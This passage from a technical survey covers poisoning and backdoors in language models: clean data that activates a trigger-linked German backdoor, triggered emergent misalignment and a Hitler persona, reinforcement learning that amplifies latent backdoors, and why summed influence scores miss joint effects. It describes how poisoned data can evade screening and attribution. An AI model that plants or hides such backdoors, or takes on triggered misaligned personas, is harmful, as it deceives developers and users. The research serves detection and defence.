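| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

The other experiments showed a similar pattern. With the bird names, the clean data that worked best gave the modern names of the same species as the archaic names, while general instructions had no effect. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. Replacing half the lists lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Unrelated data can therefore weaken the effect without eliminating it, as long as some closely matching clean data remains.

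The poison also has to exceed a minimum amount to work. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists, but it did so 18% of the time with 500 and 70% of the time with 1,500. The threshold seems to depend on how often poison appears in a batch, the set of examples processed in one training step. The team used batches of 128 examples. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 poisoned lists had no effect, even though the model took more steps. Too much clean data can therefore weaken the poison again. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000.

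The choice of optimizer, the rule for updating the weights, mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, the model never learned to answer Michael in German. It learned some of the 19th-century persona, but showed it about as often for other names as for Michael. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these runs may have had too little training. That seems plausible, since Feng and colleagues found that plain gradient descent can transmit a trait through number lists, given enough lists.

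Google's Gemma 3 4B learned the German backdoor with LoRA at every rank from 1 to 64 and with full fine-tuning, although six of the nine fully fine-tuned models later lost it. This is evidence against Nief and colleagues' view that such transfer is an artifact of LoRA.

In some cases, the poison worked without clean data. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned lists alone when there were enough of them. Its highest rate of German answers to Michael during training averaged 26% with 50,000 lists, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. Qwen3-8B also learned the behavior from 30,000 poisoned lists alone when the researchers added Michael's name to the lists after the teacher had written them. A dataset of risky financial advice was also enough to make Qwen3-8B misaligned without clean data.

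The evidence comes from two small language models and a digit classifier, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves. They used LoRA for nearly all the language-model experiments and did not test pretraining. Nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs in data collected for ordinary training.

### How a model divides the credit between task and trigger

In every poisoned list, Michael's name and the request for numbers occur together, so the student has no direct way to tell which of them goes with the teacher's trait. Clarke and colleagues describe this ambiguity with a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. It has these quantities:

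- *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- θ is the amount of the trait in a poisoned example. Clean examples have none.
- *b*_task and *b*_trig are the parts of θ that the student attributes to the task (continuing a list) and to the trigger (Michael's name).
- *q*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the task in the clean examples matches the task in the poisoned ones.
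- *a* and *c* measure how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The penalty has the same effect as adding *a* examples that contain only the task, and *c* that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait.
- *L* is *b*_trig/θ, the expected fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger.

The penalty keeps the student close to the original model. A name is a small part of a prompt, so its coefficient must be larger than the task's to change the output by the same amount. The researchers therefore assume that *c* is much larger than *a*.

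Leaving out random noise, which averages to zero, the student chooses *b*_task and *b*_trig to minimize

*n*_p(θ − *b*_task − *b*_trig)² + (*a* + *q*·*n*_c)*b*_task² + *c*·*b*_trig².

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second combines the error on the clean examples, where anything attributed to the task is a mistake, with the penalty on the task. The third is the penalty on the trigger.

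Let *r* = θ − *b*_task − *b*_trig be the part of the trait that the student fails to learn. At the minimum, changing either attribution slightly makes no difference, so both derivatives are zero. This gives

*n*_p·*r* = (*a* + *q*·*n*_c)*b*_task = *c*·*b*_trig.

It follows that *r* = *b*_trig·*c*/*n*_p and *b*_task = *b*_trig·*c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*_c). Together with *b*_trig, these must add up to θ. Dividing *b*_trig by that sum gives

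*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*_c)).

Suppose *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500, *n*_p = 5,000 and *q* = 1. Without clean data, the denominator is 1 + 0.3 + 30 = 31.3, so *L* is about 0.03. The table shows how the division changes as the number of clean examples grows.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the trigger (*L*) | Attributed to the task | Not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
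| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

With the poison alone, the student learns nearly all of the trait but links it to the task. The researchers assume that an ordinary conversation contains the name but not the task, so the trait barely appears there. Clean examples penalize linking the trait to the task, which makes the name the better predictor of the trait. Clean examples can't create the trait without the poison, so an attribution method that tested the clean lists alone would score them at zero.

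The formula also fits several other results. Unrelated data has *q* = 0 and doesn't change *L*. With unlimited clean data, *L* can't exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p), so a very small amount of poison stays weak however much clean data is added.

Clarke and colleagues point out a parallel in Pavlovian conditioning, where animals learn that a signal predicts an outcome. Suppose a dog always gets food after a light and a tone together. According to the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, if the dog strongly associates the light with food, it will learn little about the tone. If the light then sometimes appears without food, the dog's association between light and food weakens, and its association between tone and food can grow. The light corresponds to the task, the tone to Michael's name, and the light without food to the clean lists.

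The regression predicts exact numbers less well. For a fixed training set size and small *a*, it predicts a peak at a poisoned share of √*q*/(1 + √*q*). This is near 50% for clean lists that closely match the poison, but the observed peaks were at 30% and 35%. With the bird names, the rates were highest at 15% poison or less. Without clean data, the formula also keeps *L* below *a*/(*a* + *c*), or about 0.03 here, so it can't explain how Gemma learned from the poison alone. It also can't explain ordinary subliminal learning, in which a student shows the trait in conversations that contain neither the task nor a trigger.

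The role of the penalty is uncertain too. In the formula, *a* and *c* both grow in proportion to the penalty, so a stronger penalty lowers *L*. But Feng and colleagues found that, in subliminal learning without a trigger, adding a penalty let high-rank LoRA students learn a trait they otherwise barely picked up. Varying the penalty in the German experiment would show which pattern holds when there is a trigger. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

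### When clean data makes no difference or weakens a trait

Earlier research gave little reason to expect that clean data could activate a poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their poisoned documents contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra clean data had no clear effect on the backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

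These poisoned documents showed the unwanted behavior openly, so the models did not have to infer it from unrelated data. The models also always saw plenty of contrasting text. In the regression, once *q*·*n*_c is much larger than *c*, more clean data has little effect and the amount of poison determines the result. With the constants above, going from 100,000 clean examples to an unlimited number raises *L* only from 0.76 to 0.77. The two findings are therefore compatible, though nobody has fitted the regression to the pretraining results.

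Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. But for every poisoned example, the training set included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. The experiment therefore can't show what the poison would have done without these closely contrasting examples. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors.

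Clean data can also weaken a trait. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that subliminal learning nearly disappeared when 25% of the data came from a teacher without the trait. In this kind of experiment, no trigger distinguishes the two teachers' data. The clean examples therefore weaken the trait itself, because the student can't learn to link it to a feature found only in the biased teacher's examples.

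The timing of the clean data also matters. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text after a backdoor was already working, the backdoor slowly weakened.

### Clean data that confines misbehavior to certain prompts

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that diluting the bad examples with good ones can still leave the model misbehaving on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

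GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat data gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When told to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

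Training on good data afterward produced a similar but weaker result. After 10,000 helpful examples, the model that had learned from insecure code passed the standard tests. But with the coding prompt, it was still misaligned 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the prompt.

These experiments differ from homeopathic learning because the bad examples are harmful by themselves, without clean data to activate them. Adding clean data mostly confines their effect to prompts with the right cue, and on ordinary questions the interaction between the bad and clean examples is negative. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with their financial advice examples. A model trained on 1,500 examples alone gave misaligned answers 19% to 25% of the time. When they added a trigger to these examples and mixed in 30,000 clean ones, the rate was about 50% with the trigger and at most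 5.4% without it.

Some results in the larger GPT-4o do look more like homeopathic learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that for some questions, misalignment under the coding prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. They trained six models at several of the shares to check that this was not noise. Averaged over all the questions, however, more insecure code always led to more misalignment.

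Inoculation prompts can become triggers. One of the team's datasets combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favorite composer. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with any one of these answers, since many people could give it. Together, they can lead a model to adopt Hitler's identity. GPT-4.1 did this only when a prompt had the same unusual formatting instruction as the 90 questions. With that instruction, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time.

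The researchers repeated the training with a prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This nearly or completely eliminated the behavior in nine of ten models when the prompt was absent. With both the prompt and the formatting instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Some of the models also called themselves Hitler when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. They seem to have learned to respond more to the prompt's wording than to its meaning.

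Training the model on its own answers reduced the problem in one of the team's experiments. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

### Later training that strengthens a backdoor

The data that activates a backdoor can also come from a later stage of training. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used fine-tuning to plant a behavior that initially had a success rate of only 0% to 0.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones. The attacker did not have to change the reinforcement learning data or how rewards were assigned.

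The planted behavior helped the model get correct answers, so it earned more reward than the model's own attempts, much as answering in German did in Berglund and colleagues' experiment with movie reviews. Someone who checked only the model's behavior after fine-tuning and the data for reinforcement learning would find nothing suspicious in either stage.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoned model that behaves almost like a clean one until someone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning on a variety of datasets amplifies the backdoor.

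Reinforcement learning does not strengthen every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in pretraining emerged once fine-tuning had taught the model the task's format, and reinforcement learning then sometimes reduced it slightly. The difference from Zhang's result probably depends partly on whether the hidden behavior earns a reward. If it doesn't, or if its trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, there is no reason to expect this training to make it more common.

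## Why adding up individual influence scores misses joint effects

Suppose someone discovers that a finished model answers Michael in German and wants to know which training documents are responsible. The direct way to find out is leave-group-out retraining, which means removing a set of documents, training again and checking whether the behavior changes. With a large model, each test takes a lot of compute, and there are far too many possible sets to try. Training data attribution methods therefore estimate each document's contribution without retraining. Many of them score each document separately and rate a set by adding up its members' scores.

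### How to calculate an influence score

The best-known scores come from influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to machine learning. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

Let *w* be the model's weights and ℓₖ(*w*) its loss, or error, on example *k*. Training on *n* examples finds the weights *ŵ* that minimize the average loss *R*(*w*). Now give example *k* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes *R*(*w*) + ε·ℓₖ(*w*) instead. The minimum moves by some small amount Δ. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

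∇*R*(*ŵ* + Δ) + ε∇ℓₖ(*ŵ* + Δ) = 0.

The slope of *R* was already zero at *ŵ*, so for a small shift the first term is approximately *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. In the second term, ignoring Δ makes only a tiny difference, because ε is small too. This leaves *H*Δ + ε∇ℓₖ(*ŵ*) ≈ 0, or

Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓₖ(*ŵ*).

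Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing example *k* means setting ε to −1/*n*. If *f* is the behavior of interest, expressed as a number, multiplying the shift by the slope of *f* gives the estimated effect of removal:

(1/*n*) ∇*f*(*ŵ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(*ŵ*).

The gradient ∇ℓₖ is, up to sign, the direction in which the example was pulling the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training examples. If few of them constrain the weights in some direction, *H* is small in that direction, and the same pull moves the weights further.

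### From one example to a group

To estimate the effect of removing a whole set *S*, one gives all of its members the same weight change. The calculation is the same, except that the sum of their gradients replaces the single gradient:

(1/*n*) ∇*f*(*ŵ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ Σₖ∇ℓₖ(*ŵ*), summed over the examples *k* in *S*.

This is the sum of the individual scores. Heo and colleagues stress that the additivity comes from the first-order approximation and that retraining is not additive. The gradients and *H* all come from the model trained on the full dataset. Removing half of *S* and retraining would change both the other half's gradients and *H*.

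With additive scores, if the estimated effects of removing sets A and B are *a* and *b*, the estimated effect of removing both is *a* + *b*. The estimated interaction, which is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, is therefore zero whatever the data.

A model with a single weight shows how this goes wrong. Suppose it trains on five 0s and five 10s and minimizes the squared error, so the weight it learns is their average, 5. With the loss written as half the squared error, *H* is 1 and the gradient for each 10 is −5. The estimated effect of removing one 10 is therefore −0.5, close to the true change of −0.56. For removing all five, the estimates add up to −2.5, but the true change is −5. Each 10 removed leaves the remaining ones with a larger share of the data, so removing the next one changes the average more.

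### How well the sums predict retraining

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of such sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photos of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, they chose 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They mostly grouped similar examples, such as ones that shared a feature or strongly influenced the same test example, to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. They then compared each estimate with the result of retraining without that group.

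The estimates ranked the groups well, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (1 would mean the same order), but were often far off in size. The sums nearly always underestimated the effect of removing a group, except when removal improved the model's loss on a test example. The sums tend to overestimate the effect of adding examples.

These correlations surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain them. They also constructed artificial datasets in which the sum for a group has the wrong sign, so summing scores is not guaranteed to rank groups well in general. Part of the correlation may reflect group size, since the largest groups had 100 times as many examples as the smallest. The groups were coherent, but none was designed to work only in combination with another, so the test provides little evidence about complementary sets.

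### What the sum leaves out

In linear regression, one can calculate the effect of removing a group of examples exactly. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to separate two sources of error in influence estimates. The first arises even for a single example, because the true effect of removing it is the influence estimate divided by 1 − *h*ᵢ, where the leverage *h*ᵢ measures how strongly the example's own label affects the model's prediction for it. In the example with ten numbers, each has a leverage of 0.1, so the estimate of −0.5 becomes a true effect of −0.5 / 0.9, or about −0.56.

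The other error would remain even if every individual score were exact. Let *A*ᵢ and *A*ⱼ be the true effects of removing examples *i* and *j* separately. The effect of removing both is

[(1 − *h*ᵢ)(1 − *h*ⱼ)(*A*ᵢ + *A*ⱼ) + *h*ᵢⱼ*C*] / [(1 − *h*ᵢ)(1 − *h*ⱼ) − *h*ᵢⱼ²].

The cross-leverage *h*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly one example's label affects the prediction for the other, and *C* depends on the model's errors on both. If *h*ᵢⱼ is zero, the joint effect equals *A*ᵢ + *A*ⱼ, so the sum is correct. Otherwise the denominator is smaller, which can amplify the joint effect, and the term with *C* can cancel part of it.

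Amplification can be very large among copies of the same example. Removing *c* copies has *c*(1 − *h*)/(1 − *ch*) times the effect of removing one, where *h* is the leverage of each copy. For the five 10s, this is 9 times, while adding the individual effects gives 5. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3 each, it is 21 times instead of 3, because the model barely changes as long as one or two copies remain. Koh and colleagues likewise found that the underestimate is worst when little similar data remains after the removal.

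### The diluted poison as a worked example

In the regression by Clarke and colleagues, the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger is

*L* = 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*_c)).

The following calculation is not theirs, but an original application of influence functions to their published formula. It uses the same constants as before: *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, with *n*_p = 5,000 poisoned and *n*_c = 100,000 clean examples, which makes *L* about 0.76. Giving every poisoned example slightly more weight has the same effect as slightly increasing *n*_p, so the group's influence follows directly from the derivative of *L*:

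- For each poisoned example, the derivative is *L*²·*c*/*n*_p², or about 0.000035. Multiplying by 5,000 gives an estimated drop of 0.17 if all the poison is removed. The true drop is 0.76, since *L* is zero without poison.
- For each clean example, the derivative is *L*²·*qc*/(*a* + *q*·*n*_c)², or about 0.000000087. Multiplying by 100,000 gives an estimated drop of 0.009. The true drop is 0.73, since *L* falls to 0.03 without clean data.

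Removing either the poison or the clean data eliminates nearly all of the trait, even though these estimates attribute 95% of the total influence to the poison and make the clean data look irrelevant. The table shows the effect of gradually removing the clean data.

| Clean examples left | True *L* | *L* estimated from the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 50,000 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
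| 10,000 | 0.690 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.366 | 0.752 |
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.752 |

Removing the first 50,000 clean examples has almost no effect, because the remaining ones provide the same contrast, but removing the last few thousand has a very large effect. The clean examples are therefore redundant with one another but, as a set, complementary to the poison. The derivative measures only the effect of removals at the top of the table, where clean data is plentiful.

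The scores are still useful for removing the backdoor in this case. A poisoned example scores about 400 times higher than a clean one, so removing the 5,000 highest-scoring examples would remove exactly the poisoned examples, and the backdoor with them. But the scores would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the clean lists were safe to reuse with other data.

An influence score also depends on the other data used in training. In a model trained only on the 5,000 poisoned examples, each one has about 1/570 of the influence it has in the mixture, while clean examples have very high influence scores. The derivative predicts that adding 100 clean examples will raise *L* by 0.061, close to the true increase of 0.057. Extrapolating to 100,000 clean examples gives an increase of 61, which is impossible because *L* can't exceed 1. Influence scores calculated for the poison-only model can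 reveal that a small amount of clean data activates the poison, but choosing that model requires already suspecting the combination.

### Adding a set and removing it

Even with exact retraining, the measured effect of a set of documents can differ greatly depending on whether one adds the set to the training data or removes it. Adding the set matters for screening before training, where the goal is to predict what it will do to the model. Attribution after training depends on removal, since the goal is to determine whether the model would still behave the same way without the set.

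| Set | Increase in *L* when added alone | Drop in *L* when removed from the mixture | Drop estimated from influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 clean examples | 0 | 0.73 | 0.009 |
| Sum of the two | 0.03 | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Both sets at once | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

Testing each set alone before training misses almost all of the complementary effect. Removing each set after training and retraining reveals the effect but counts it twice, because each removal destroys the same joint effect. In general, for an interaction *I*, the two removal effects add up to the total plus *I*, and the two addition effects add up to the total minus *I*. Here *I* is 0.73, so the sums are 1.49 and 0.03. Because the removal effects add up to almost twice the whole effect, it makes no sense to use them to divide responsibility for the backdoor into percentages.

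The errors reverse when sets are redundant, as with the two that each raised the rate of product recommendations from 2% to 30% but together raised it only to 32%. Removing either one from the mixture lowers the rate by only 2 points, so neither seems to matter, although together they cause the entire 30-point increase. An investigator would have to remove both at once to discover this.

Real datasets can contain both kinds of interaction. With only the three parity equations from earlier, removing any one lowers the chance of correctly naming X2 from 100% to 50%. The three individual effects add up to 150 percentage points, although removing all three equations lowers the chance by only 50. But Treutlein and colleagues trained on 32,000 such documents. Removing one would change almost nothing, because many other combinations of equations determine the same variable.

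### When adding up the scores is enough

Adding up individual scores works well when effects accumulate. If every coin flip adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a conclusion, the effect of removing a hundred flips is the sum of their individual effects. No single score stands out, so adding up the scores for each source is more useful than reading the highest-scoring documents. Koh and colleagues did this for sentence pairs written by paid workers, grouping the pairs by worker. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects was between 0.77 and 0.86.

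Influence estimates also depend on whether *f* is the log-odds of a behavior or its rate. Take the earlier example of two sets that each add 3 to the log-odds and together raise the rate to 50%. If *f* is the log-odds and each set contributes in proportion to its weight, the influence estimates are exactly 3 and 3. If *f* is the rate, its slope at 50% is 25 points per unit of log-odds, so the estimate for each set is 75 points. Adding these estimates predicts that removing both sets would lower the rate by 150 points, which is impossible when the rate is only 50%. The user can choose *f*, and log-odds are usually the better choice for detecting accumulation.

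Sums can also be accurate when the group is small and its examples are mostly unrelated. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each score for the example's own leverage, then add up the results. For logistic regression with many features and few examples, this predicted the effect of removing 0.1% to 5% of the data much better than ordinary influence. They prove that the corrected sum stays close to a more exact estimate if no example has much cross-influence on another, although their bound on the error grows with the square of the number of examples removed. The correction does little for large sets of similar examples. For the five 10s, it changes the estimate from −2.5 to −2.8, still far from −5.

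Joint effects violate these conditions by definition. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) argues that no method that adds up fixed scores can represent redundancy or complementarity, so the problem extends beyond influence functions. Second-order corrections can capture some of what the sum leaves out.

### Further errors in large networks

The individual scores have been nearly exact so far, but they may not be for a neural network. Their derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that there is only one minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that large networks usually have many equally good solutions and that developers stop training before it converges.

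In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence estimates with the results of removing single examples and retraining. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and true changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. But the estimates closely matched how the finished network would change if one pushed it away from an example while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

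Bae and colleagues argue that this alternative is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples, but it may be less suitable for joint effects. The varied biographies of celebrities changed how a model stored facts about other people, and a small adjustment to the finished model would not necessarily show what it would have learned without those biographies. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the first-order approximation rises sharply as one removes more examples, which is a problem when scoring groups.

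Practical methods have to approximate the Hessian, which adds another source of error. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full matrix would have 64 billion billion entries, making it far too large to store or invert. One of the most common approximations, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and represents its part of the matrix by two much smaller ones, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Researchers usually also add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal because the matrix may otherwise have no usable inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that a poor approximation can make attribution substantially worse.

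Other methods avoid assuming convergence by following the training run step by step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that these methods usually assume plain gradient descent, although nearly all developers use the AdamW optimizer. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at the learning rates where the corrected method did best. At a higher learning rate, the corrected figure for Llama was only 0.28. All of these figures are for leaving one example out of one training step, so they don't test how accurate the scores are when added up for a group.

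The choice of optimizer could matter even more for the diluted poison, which never produced the German backdoor when Clarke and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent. A score that assumes plain gradient descent might therefore describe training in which the backdoor would not have appeared.

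## Attribution methods that score groups of documents

Adding up influence scores assumes that the weights shift in proportion to the number of examples removed, and that the behavior of interest changes in proportion to that shift. Both assumptions are approximations, and researchers have developed a correction for each. Others avoid both by training many models on different subsets of the data and learning from the results.

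### Correcting the estimated shift in the weights

Removing a large group changes how strongly the remaining data hold the weights in place. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, extended influence functions to account for this. Let *p* be the share of the *n* training examples that belong to the group *S*. Let *u*_S be the sum of the group's gradients multiplied by the inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹, so that the ordinary estimate of the shift is *u*_S/*n*. Let *H*_S be the average Hessian of the group's own examples. For removing the group, their formula gives a shift of

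(1/*n*) · 1/(1 − *p*) · [*u*_S + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*H*⁻¹*H*_S*u*_S − *u*_S)].

The factor 1/(1 − *p*) appears because each remaining example makes up a larger share of the data after the group is removed. The rest of the correction accounts for how the group's curvature differs from the average. If the group constrained the weights unusually strongly in some direction, removing it lets them move further in that direction.

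In the earlier example with five 0s and five 10s, the summed scores gave a change of −2.5 for removing the 10s, when the true change was −5. Here *p* is 0.5 and all examples have the same curvature, so the corrected estimate, −2.5/(1 − 0.5) = −5, is exact.

The correction adds little computation, since it needs only one more Hessian-vector product. Basu and colleagues tested it on logistic regression with artificial data and handwritten digits, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the examples. They mostly looked at one misclassified test example. On the digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15% for groups from a single class. For random groups, it made little difference until the groups were large. In a neural network with two hidden layers, both the ordinary and the corrected estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

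### Correcting for the curvature of the behavior

Heo and colleagues keep the ordinary estimate of the shift and correct the other approximation. Let *f* be a number that one wants to minimize, such as the loss on a test question, and let *H*_f be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The estimated effect of removing the group is

(1/*n*) ∇*f*ᵀ*u*_S + (1/(2*n*²)) *u*_Sᵀ*H*_f*u*_S.

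The first term is the sum of the individual scores. Since *u*_S is itself a sum, with one part *u*ᵢ for each example, the other term is a sum over pairs of examples. Each pair contributes

κ(*i*, *j*) = *u*ᵢᵀ*H*_f*u*ⱼ.

If *f* curves upward in every direction, κ measures similarity. It is positive when two examples move the weights in ways that affect *f* alike, and negative when their effects are opposed. Adding examples instead of removing them changes the sign of the first term but not of the pairwise term. Adding two similar examples therefore lowers the loss by less than their separate scores predict.

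For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues show that κ is the product of the model's errors on the two examples and a measure of how similar their inputs are. The errors have the same sign only when the labels match. Two similar inputs are therefore redundant if they share a label and complementary if they don't, because differently labeled examples together show where the boundary between the classes lies. The poisoned and clean images in the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues are complementary in this way, since they show the same digits with different labels.

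Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on digits to a ResNet-9 image classifier. They usually removed 400 examples at a time, one chosen at random and the 399 for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Their method ranked the groups more accurately than the summed scores did in all six cases, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.67. Also correcting the shift in the weights made little difference or made the ranking much worse. They suggest that a neural network's solution may not change smoothly as the data is reweighted. Because all the groups consisted of similar examples, the experiments mainly tested redundancy.

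They also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples (5%) from a pool of about 270,000, one at a time, taking into account those already chosen.

| Selection method | GSM8K (school math) | AQuA (algebra) | Average of seven tasks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 | none |
| Highest individual influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 31 |
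| LESS (similarity of gradients) | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 | 315 |
| RDS+ (similarity of internal activations) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 61.1 | 23 |
| Heo and colleagues | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 | 31 |

The method did best on five of the seven tasks. It differs from selection by individual influence only in the pairwise term, which raised the average by nearly 10 points with almost no extra computation. This is good evidence that redundancy matters in real fine-tuning data. The most influential examples tend to resemble each other, so choosing them by individual score was worse than choosing at random.

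### Where these corrections fall short

The two corrections address different errors, as the example of the ten numbers illustrates. Let the loss *f* be half the squared error on a new example with the value 10. Removing the five 10s from the training data lowers the weight from 5 to 0 and raises *f* from 12.5 to 50.

| Estimate | Change in the weight | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of individual scores | −2.5 | +12.5 |
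| Heo and colleagues | −2.5 | +15.6 |
| Basu and colleagues | −5 | +25 |
| Corrected shift, used in both terms of Heo and colleagues' formula | −5 | +37.5 |
| Retraining | −5 | +37.5 |

If *f* is the weight itself, *H*_f is zero, and Heo and colleagues' formula gives −2.5 again. The pairwise term disappears for any behavior that is linear in the weights, such as the log-odds of an answer in logistic regression, however strongly the examples interact in training. In a neural network the log-odds are not linear in the weights, so the term remains, but it still leaves out how removing one group changes the effect of the others on the weights.

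That omission may matter more than the curvature of *f*. Deng and colleagues broke down the error in influence scores for a small network trained on handwritten digits. After they accounted for the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from misestimating the shift in the weights. However, they removed single examples from single training steps, and the curvature should matter more when a large group is removed.

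The diluted poison is difficult even for a perfect second-order method. In the regression by Clarke and colleagues, removing the 100,000 clean examples lowers the part of the trait linked to the trigger by 0.73. The first derivative predicts a drop of only 0.009, and adding the second derivative raises the prediction to 0.017. Each further term of the series is 98.8% as large as the one before, so reaching half of the true drop would take 58 terms.

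The true size of the interaction in this example is also 0.73, but the mixed second derivative for poisoned and clean examples predicts 0.004. All these derivatives describe only small changes to the full mixture.

### Learning from many training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a more direct approach. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test image, they recorded the margin, the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training images:

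margin ≈ θ₀ + Σᵢθᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier trained on image *i* and 0 if it did not. To predict the effect of removing a group, one adds up the group's weights θᵢ.

Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so training all 300,000 took about 1,400 GPU-hours. The same classifiers can be used for every test image. But if each run took an hour, as fine-tuning a language model easily can, the same number of runs would take one GPU 34 years.

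The predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the actual margins on new random halves. The predicted effects of removing 10 to 1,280 selected images had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects.

An additive formula can do this well because it describes average effects. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* that if one fits the formula without a penalty on large weights, θᵢ is the average effect of adding example *i* across random choices of the other data. Any effect that depends on a combination of two or more examples becomes part of the fitting error.

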